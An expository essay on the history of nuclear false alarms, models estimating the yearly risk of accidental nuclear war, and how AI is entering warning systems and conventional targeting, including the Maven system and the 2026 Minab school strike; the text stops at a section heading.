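Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. The alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which looked like rocket exhaust from the satellites' position in orbit. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false because he thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches, but at first this was weak evidence because they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon.

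Petrov's decision was not the only safeguard against a nuclear war, though people often say he prevented one. He did not control any missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and the political leaders would have had to order a launch, probably while the radars showed nothing. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement straight away. Miles argues that its officers would have questioned it if they had lived in constant fear of an American attack.

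The generals' reaction is good evidence that they were not looking for a reason to fire, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to an officer who told them the attack was real. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, thought Andropov's deep distrust of the Americans made such a report dangerous. Petrov, an engineer, later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. The satellites gave at most 25 minutes' notice, so anyone who received the warning would have had little time to find the mistake.

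### Was Able Archer a war scare?

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO rehearsed its procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Many books describe it as the closest the world came to nuclear war after 1962. According to these books, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. If they are right, this was a clear case in which inadvertent escalation almost happened, because no equipment had failed and NATO was only practising.

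The claim came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. A 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisory board supported it, concluding that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". When the report came out in 2015, the National Security Archive announced in *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* that the war scare had been real.

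Miles found no sign in East German, Czechoslovak and other Warsaw Pact records that leaders had considered a first strike. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the script of the exercise in advance, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Some Soviet units had raised their readiness, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Leaders who feared an attack would have been unlikely to end the alert at that point.

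Miles also disputes the role of RYaN, a Soviet project that supposedly convinced the Kremlin that an attack was coming. Its computers were meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack by analysing hundreds of indicators, such as full car parks at government offices and the mass slaughter of livestock. In 1983 it was still a research project, and officials were arguing about which indicators to include. They did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986.

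Miles has the stronger case about what Soviet leaders intended, because the opposing side infers Soviet fears largely from Western documents. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and many of Miles's witnesses were speaking years later about whether they or their colleagues had panicked. The two militaries could also have alarmed each other, whatever the Politburo intended. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. If American units had gone on alert too, the Soviets would have had a real reason to worry.

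### A research rocket and a stray missile

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a Trident missile from an American submarine, and even a single missile could have been an attempt to blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

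This alarm reached a higher level of command than any of the American or Soviet ones described above, but it came when relations were good. It is also unclear how seriously Yeltsin took it. He revealed the story himself, when the war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reason to draw press attention away from it.

On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. The missile, which carried no warhead, crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. Pakistan's military said it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. It damaged property but killed nobody. India admitted the mistake two days later. An inquiry found that departures from standard procedures had caused the launch, and the air force dismissed three officers.

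Pakistan tracked the missile but could not have known what it was carrying. It did not retaliate, but it protested publicly and complained that India had not warned it at once, although the two countries' military commanders have a hotline. The missile crashed before anyone could have explained it, so a call could only have helped Pakistan decide how to respond afterwards. The same accident would have been much harder to excuse in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory.

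### What stopped the alarms

In most of these cases, someone could check the warning against evidence that the same fault had not affected. Direct sensor readings showed that the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false, and continued tracking showed that the Norwegian rocket was not a threat. Petrov had less evidence, and relied on what he knew about how an attack would probably look and the weaknesses of a new system.

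Political calm helped because it made an attack seem unlikely, and individuals' willingness to wait also helped. In November 1962 the British intelligence officer Gervase Cowell received a coded telephone signal in Moscow that meant a Soviet attack was imminent. Its supposed sender was Oleg Penkovsky, a double agent whom the Soviets had arrested the month before. Cowell did not pass the warning to London, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

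These protections may fail together, because a crisis ends the calm and makes waiting look riskier. People may also lose sources of information, as the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 did when they lost contact with Moscow.

SAC started its bombers' engines before checking the data, because aircraft on the ground were vulnerable. Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent, since the crews would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and senior leaders would still have had to take many more steps before sending the bombers to their targets. But an opponent might see the preparations and respond with its own alert. When journalists asked in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

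### Are such accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he singled out two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows quickly from another, leaving little time or slack to correct a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely disrupts the others.

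Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they come from how the system is built. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. NORAD's test messages are an example. Perrow also saw a conflict in managing such systems. Operators need freedom to deal with unexpected problems, but when things happen fast they also need to follow a central plan exactly.

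High-reliability theorists were more optimistic. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast-moving but have few serious accidents. They credited this record to backup systems and personnel, leaders who put safety first, well-trained staff with the authority to act on the spot, and constant learning from mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they should have been an easy case for the optimists. The forces had plenty of money and discipline, and everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental war. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents, including some that safeguards had caused.

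In October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war was starting, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Strategic Air Command also kept a bomber circling over the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, to report if an attack destroyed the radar. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan argued that if it had hit the radar, the loss of contact could have looked like an attack.

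Sagan also doubted that the organisations learned enough. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, NORAD was again running simulations on equipment connected to the live warning system. Sagan thought that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician because otherwise they would have had to admit that the design was poor.

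He concluded that Perrow's normal accident theory explained this history better. La Porte replied that Sagan had tested a straw man, since his group had described how certain organisations avoid accidents without promising that any organisation could always do so. Normal accident theory is also hard to test. It predicts that a serious accident will happen eventually but not how soon, so decades without an accidental nuclear war cannot refute it. Near misses show that components fail and interact, but the theory also requires that the failures eventually get past everyone who might stop them.

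### Fragility or working safeguards?

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Pelopidas and co-authors for the London think tank Chatham House, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war. Tertrais examines dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945 in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and rejects luck as the explanation. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been careful, and that few of the incidents came anywhere near nuclear use. The historian Francis Gavin largely agrees, writing in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

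How close an incident came to nuclear war can be judged by what else would have had to go wrong. In June 1980, officers would have had to ignore the satellites and radars, NORAD's commander would have had to confirm an attack that NORAD's own screens did not show, and the president would have had to order a launch. On this measure, Tertrais is right about the faulty chip and probably about the training tape. If Miles is right, Able Archer was not among the closest calls either. On B-59, the decision lay with a few exhausted men who had lost touch with Moscow. Even if they never came close to firing the torpedo, less stood in the way of its use than of a launch in any of the warning-system failures.

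Luck mattered as well as the careful people Tertrais emphasises. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, acted sensibly, but it was luck that he was travelling on B-59 and not on one of the other three submarines. Sagan similarly argues that if the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, the same officers might have been quicker to believe them.

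These cases do not give a reliable count of successes or failures, which is one reason estimates of the probability of nuclear war vary so much. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* recommends studying close calls because nuclear use is so rare, but researchers can only study the ones they know about. The commanders of the Soviet submarines kept the B-59 story quiet for more than thirty years, and the public did not learn of the alert of 28 May 1980 for decades. In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NORAD had fixed some of the faults behind its false reports, but that the reports "have not stopped".

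## How likely is an unintended nuclear war?

Nobody can say precisely how likely an unintended nuclear war is, because there has never been one. Researchers rely on the record of years without a nuclear war, models of how a false alarm might lead to a launch, and expert judgement.

### What 77 years without a nuclear war can show

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the probability of war is the same every year, p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 77 years without a war is (1 − p)^77. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3.8%, so a higher yearly risk is hard to reconcile with the record. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives a similar answer. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is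 roughly 3/n, and 3/77 is 3.9% a year.

Risks below that bound are much harder to tell apart. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still have been a 46% chance of 77 years without a war. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%, so the record favours the lower figure by only two to one. If the annual risk is p, the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. Over 50 years, that chance is about 5% at 0.1% a year, about 39% at 1% a year, and 86% at the upper bound of 3.9% a year.

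The risk has not been constant. Neither side had long-range missiles or warning satellites in 1949, so the early years are poor evidence about the danger of launching on a false warning. Barrett and colleagues start counting in about 1975, when the present American warning and launch procedures came into use. Their 37 years of data gave them a bound of 8%. Counting from the same year to 2026 gives 3/51, or about 6%.

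### A model of war by false alarm

The best-known attempt to improve on this is the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, which covers only wars that begin when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack by the other. They use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen for a war to start, and add the rates of separate routes that could each lead to war.

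In the model, a false alarm leads to war if officers present it to the leader as a probable attack and the leader then fires. Suppose the two countries together have two serious false alarms a year, officers present one in sixty of them as a probable attack, and leaders fire in a third of those cases. The risk is then 2 × 1/60 × 1/3, or about 1% a year. The main inputs are below, with some of the values from the model's *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

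| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins in a given year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms from one sensor system, per country | 43–255 a year | US figures, 1977–83 |
| Alarms that reach a threat assessment conference, per country | 0 or 2 a year | US figures, 1977–83 |
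| Average time to identify a false alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the 1995 Norwegian rocket |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The model usually requires a second sensor system to confirm an alarm, but waives this in a crisis if nobody can explain the signal in time. This follows Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. NORAD treated any two as grounds for high confidence, so political tension could take the place of the second sensor.

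The chance that a false alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed to identify one. If y is 3.5 minutes and a president has 20 minutes, the chance is about 0.3%. For an apparent submarine attack on the United States during a crisis, the model's most likely value of w is 3.25 minutes, which raises the chance to about 40%. For Russia, the most likely value is effectively zero, so hardly any such alarm would be explained in time.

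Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The median chance of war was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. Over 50 years, that range corresponds to a chance of war between 1% and 97%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. Crises therefore account for about half of the average risk, although the model's inputs imply that the two countries spend well under 1% of the time in one.

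The estimate depends most on how often a leader would launch. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, after which Yeltsin did not launch. Their formula for events that have never happened turns that case into an average launch probability of one in three. A single decision by a president who may not have believed the alarm is weak evidence of what other leaders would do. If the real chance in calm times were one in a hundred, that part of the estimate would be over thirty times smaller. For a crisis, they had no cases and treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages one in two.

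Barrett and colleagues accept that inputs like these are probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. They also note that the engineer Martin Hellman had estimated about 1% a year by a different method. Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, so it supports their estimate less than it seems to.

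### What experts and forecasters expect

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of its kind, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. They mainly asked about a catastrophe in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people, whatever the cause. They also asked about an accidental detonation and about a detonation after a false warning, using Barrett and colleagues' definition of the latter.

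*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Respondents said whether they expected any state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, so the result is the share who expected it, not a probability.

| Survey | Event | Result |
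|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% |
| Williams and colleagues | Detonation after a false warning, before 2030 | Experts 1.3%, superforecasters 0.1% |
| Williams and colleagues | Accidental detonation, before 2030 | Experts 1%, superforecasters 0.05% |
| Aylward and colleagues | Any nuclear use within ten years | 22% of respondents expect it |

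The false-warning question is the closest to the Barrett model. Spread over the period the question covered, the experts' median is about 0.2% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.02%. Both are well below the model's median of 0.9%, even though the question included every nuclear-armed state. The superforecasters' figure is at the bottom of the model's range. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.1% to 10%.

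None of these surveys estimates inadvertent escalation separately. Williams and colleagues defined a deliberate detonation as one ordered on accurate information. If a leader correctly saw that the enemy was bombing missile submarines and launched a nuclear strike in response, the detonation would probably count as deliberate, even if neither side had wanted a nuclear war. No figure in the table therefore covers unintended nuclear war as a whole.

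It is hard to know whose judgement to trust. Superforecasters have beaten experts at predicting political events, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that were settled within six months. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, against a country that did not know they existed and could not retaliate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That gives forecasters almost nothing to check themselves against. In 2005 the median expert in a survey by Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. There was no attack, but the forecast implied an 80% chance of that.

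Opinions can also change quickly. In the Atlantic Council's previous survey, 48% of respondents expected nuclear use within ten years, more than double the latest figure. The share who expected Russia to use a nuclear weapon fell from 26% to 15%. Such a large change in one year probably reflects the news from Ukraine more than any new knowledge about the decade ahead.

### Should there be a maximum acceptable risk?

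Nuclear-armed states could also agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, as Saltini and Pan (2024) propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. Every state's command system would have to stay within that limit, whether or not it used AI. Their example is 1 in 10 million a year. They argue that a promise to keep humans in control does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators originally told reactor operators which safety features to install, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. A major study in 1975 began to estimate those likelihoods, and regulators relied on such estimates more and more after Three Mile Island. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Under this approach, the regulator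 sets the required result and the operator chooses how to achieve it. The regulators illustrate this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device.

To apply this to a command system, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with one fault and follows what might happen next. Saltini and Pan start with an AI system that reports a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it when they check the original data. If both fail, the false report becomes the basis for recommending a strike. Suppose this fault occurs once a year, automatic checks miss it one time in 1,000, operators miss it one time in 100, and a leader acts on it one time in 10. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in a million a year, ten times the proposed limit. The analysts would repeat this for every possible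 starting fault, add up the results, and change the design if the total was too high.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently. If the operators used the same software to examine the data, they might miss every error that the automatic checks had missed. The risk in this example would then be 1 in 10,000.

No government could show from experience that it met the limit, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. It would have to rely on a model, and the Barrett model shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Even the bottom of its main range, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the limit. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves and collect failure records from many plants, but nobody has comparable data on presidents' decisions. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures,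 and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

Checking compliance would be harder still. A power company answers to a regulator, but nuclear-armed states have no authority above them and are unlikely to show their rivals how their command systems might fail. Each government would therefore assess its own systems, and one that feared falling behind would have reason to choose optimistic assumptions. Saltini and Pan concede that commitments about AI would be exceedingly difficult to verify, although they consider a shared safety goal more practical than detailed rules. Even without an accurate total, the exercise could help a government compare two designs or find a check that depends on the same software as the system it is meant to check.

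### Can anyone measure what AI adds?

AI could raise or lower the inputs to the Barrett model. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, also considers how AI could increase or decrease nuclear risk. Software that analysed signals faster would leave fewer alarms unexplained. In the earlier example of a president with 3.25 minutes, halving the average time to identify a false alarm would cut the share still unexplained from about 40% to 16%.

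Better software could also reduce the number of false alarms, while an unreliable system could add new ones. Officers would be more likely to pass an alarm on, and leaders more likely to launch, if they trusted the software too much. Both probabilities would fall if the software helped people find mistakes. Because these inputs are multiplied together, software that halved the number of false alarms would not reduce the risk if it also made leaders twice as likely to act on those that remained.

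Many specialists worry most about AI's effect on human decisions. In a survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 42 experts on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction ranked the risks of AI in nuclear weapon systems. Wrong or ambiguous AI-assisted recommendations were a top-three risk for 62% of them, and the same share ranked automation bias under time pressure that high. According to the full survey report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the outcome these experts fear most is accidental. These findings do not show how much AI would change the probability of war.

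Williams and colleagues come closest to providing such a number. They asked how much the risk of a catastrophe would fall if the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly developed a way to assess AI in their command systems and agreed not to use high-risk models there. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 7%. An expert who started with a risk of 5% would therefore lower it to 4%, and a superforecaster who started with 1% would lower it to 0.93%. Both groups evidently thought AI mattered, but their answers measure how much they expected one policy to help. That policy might leave some of AI's dangers in place and also prevent dangers unrelated to AI.

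Engineers could measure some of the inputs directly by testing a system on recorded signals or timing officers in exercises with and without it. People outside the military would probably never see the results. Barrett and colleagues had to use American false-alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 because NORAD had released none since the mid-1980s.

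## Where are automation and AI already used between sensor and launch?

Computers have helped the United States watch for a nuclear attack since the 1950s, but there is little public evidence that modern AI takes part. Armed forces have used AI far more openly in conventional war, above all in the American and Israeli war with Iran that began in February 2026. This use matters for nuclear weapons because nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks and people.

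### American warning systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. Hays traces the American system to projects such as the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a 1950s network for detecting Soviet bombers. Today's early-warning systems are still semi-automated. They detect and track possible missile launches, while human operators interpret the information and judge the threat (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

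Machine learning could help at the tracking stage, when software pieces together an object's path, or track, from successive sensor readings. Some tracks turn out not to be missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a classifier for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In November 2026 Agahi still described what the software could do "if successful", so it is safer to treat it as a development project than as a working part of the warning system.

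Agahi also describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd patterns in sensor data that suggest broken equipment. A check like the second might have helped with the faulty chip of June 1980.

Cyber defence is the clearest current example of AI in NC3. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions it as an area where work continues. It is increasingly needed because the military is replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, which are faster but give hackers more ways in. Software that detects intruders is a less direct risk than software that assesses warnings, because it isn't used to determine whether a nuclear attack is under way. It could still do harm if it wrongly flagged a genuine message as an intrusion and blocked it.

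Some specialists think AI has spread further. Participants in a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 experts said it was already part of some NC3 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They also listed eight areas where AI could be used, from weapons research and maintenance to warning, planning and advice to the president. They considered research among the less risky uses and decision support potentially an extreme risk. But the list covers possible uses, and the statement about NC3 does not identify the components or the kind of AI in them.

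### What Strategic Command has promised

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said the command needed data scientists, and he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems. This suggests that much of the adoption was still to come.

Cotton also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the warnings and briefings that reach the president as well as the launch order. It still allows software to do much of the preparation, as long as a person approves the result.

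Congress addressed a narrower set of functions in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The statement covers the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the rule that people must take positive action to carry out an order. These safeguards mostly protect against an accidental or unauthorised launch. The words Hays quotes do not mention the assessment of warnings, which is the stage where a false alarm would do harm.

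Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon was mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. As outside analysts, they cannot see every classified project, but their judgement fits Cotton's description of a command still looking for staff. Their judgement may soon be outdated, because in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy that treats adoption as a race.

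### Plans for tracking space and missile threats

The most detailed public plan is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The call closed on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of threats in space and from missiles. The unit says existing tools have trouble telling apart objects that are close together.

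The software must show new data within five seconds of its arrival, preferably within two. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report, so a five-second delay would leave people nearly all of that time to examine the result. The system must also handle surges from the normal 20 to 30 megabytes a minute up to about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Such a surge might well come during an attack or a crisis, when an error would be most dangerous.

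Each alert would come with a confidence score, a record of where the data came from, and an explanation of the reasoning. Bidders could strengthen their proposals by offering synthetic data. This might make up for the lack of real attacks to learn from, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

The alerts are meant for people and other machines, with a human in the loop, on the loop or not involved. The project description does not mention nuclear weapons. If the software did feed the president's warning conferences, Cotton's promise would seem to rule out operating it without a human.

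Other projects concern missile defence, which has very little time to tell real warheads from decoys. In February 2026 the same office asked companies for sensors that could do this from a satellite or an interceptor, and it hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*). Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, has signed twenty agreements with twelve companies for space-based interceptors. It says the interceptors must work with AI to counter fast and manoeuvrable missiles, and it plans a demonstration by 2028. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) also reports that Northrop Grumman has partnered with the AI company Camgian, and the arms maker BAE with Scale AI.

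These are all plans or early contracts. They show that the Pentagon wants AI to interpret missile data, but not that AI already does so in the system that would warn the president.

### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

The other eight nuclear-armed states have disclosed much less about their use of AI. The best-known examples from Moscow date from the Soviet era, before modern AI. They include Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating if the leadership had been destroyed, and the 1980s RYaN project. Neither is evidence of what Russia's warning centres use today.

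China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step but think much work remains. The commitment also gives little information about the software that detects missiles or advises the leadership.

The lack of public evidence about AI in the nuclear systems of Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could mean that these countries use little of it or that they keep it secret. The United States publishes its tenders and holds open hearings, so outsiders know most about its systems, but this doesn't mean it has automated the most.

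### How conventional software can affect a nuclear decision

Software can influence a nuclear decision without being installed in a nuclear system, for example through shared sensors. The infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect conventional missile launches, and recent wars have produced many of these. Hays cites Israel's interception of Houthi missiles in space and large conventional exchanges between India and Pakistan, and notes that engineers in the 1960s did not design the American command system for such conditions. A program that sorts launches for missile defence could therefore affect what nuclear warning officers see.

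The Pentagon is also trying to connect the sensors and forces of all its services through a programme called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Hays writes that the new NC3 must fit in with this programme, but worries that nuclear safety could lose out to other goals. A shared network can give commanders more evidence for checking a warning, but it can also send the same mistaken assessment to several headquarters at once, where each copy may look like confirmation of the others.

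The third link is the intelligence analysts and senior commanders who use AI in a conventional war and would also advise the president if that war became a nuclear crisis. If NORAD still accepts intelligence in place of a second sensor, as Blair described, a mistaken AI summary of that intelligence could help turn a single doubtful signal into a high-confidence warning. This is an inference from how the procedure worked, and there is no documented case of it.

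Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, 2026) draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to make a stronger claim, that the AI used in Iran is moving into "left of launch" operations. These try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, and can involve cyber attacks, sabotage or air strikes. The term dates to at least 2014, and the United States used such methods against North Korean missile tests under President Obama.

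Boguslaw's argument is compatible with Scharre and Depp's. The Pentagon could give nuclear operations a low priority and still use its intelligence software to search for another country's missile launchers. That country might then fear for its second-strike capability, whether or not the Pentagon considered the software nuclear. But the move from Iran to nuclear targets is Boguslaw's interpretation of scattered evidence, and nobody has confirmed such a deployment.

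### What AI did in the war with Iran

The main American targeting program in the Iran war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have AI sift drone and satellite footage. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how officers plan a strike in the system by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. The system can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions for an attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, it had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons.

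Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Accounts differ on how much Claude did. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarises relevant documents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day of the war. That number may be the total for the whole system, since several kinds of software contribute to a target list.

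None of these accounts describes software choosing a target and firing at it without human approval. Maven was a decision-support system, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people altogether. Military leaders say Maven has made targeting much faster, but the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, points out that many claims about the effectiveness of such technology remain untested.

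### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval facility in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died. Other counts differ somewhat, but all are above 100.

The published evidence points first to old data, although critics were quick to suspect AI. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, cites two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. They said Central Command, which ran the campaign, had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources add that the compound had probably been on a decades-old American target list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for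 the school, and Iranian business listings included it.

People also missed several chances to correct the data. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others overlooked the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they had the same old information, they had little reason to doubt it. In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings for the sake of "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. In the version carried by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, the sources said that this contributed directly to the strike.

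The role of software is less clear. One of the two central failures in the Los Angeles Times account was that military computer systems did not exchange information, which is a software problem but not an AI one. Albergotti's sources blame people and say AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested such a comparison, but it is not known whether any did. An AI system working only from the old target list would have repeated the list's mistake.

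There is no public evidence that AI selected the school, but officials have not publicly ruled out that Maven helped rank the target or prepare the strike. When journalists asked whether AI had been involved, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Agahi presents Minab as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. There is good evidence that the intelligence went unchecked, but only weak evidence that anyone relied on an AI assessment of this target.

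Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes (text carried by Egypt Independent). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams (2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*).

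Even if AI played no part at Minab, it could make similar errors more common. A commentary in Lawfare, a national security publication, argues that bad data probably caused the strike and that AI lets such data do harm faster and on a larger scale. If 1% of the entries on a target list were out of date, a thousand targets would include about ten bad ones, and reviewers would have only a day or two to find them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to meet the duty to take all feasible precautions, which applies whether a person or a program picked the target.

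Minab also shows how a human check can fail even when nobody trusts a machine too much. If the reviewers of the Minab target had only the old file, they had nothing independent to check it against, unlike the officers who caught the false alarms of June 1980. The same weakness could cause inadvertent escalation in a war between nuclear powers. If a country had moved nuclear command equipment into a building that an old file listed as an ordinary barracks, a conventional strike on the building could look like the start of an attack on the country's nuclear forces.

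### The companies behind the software

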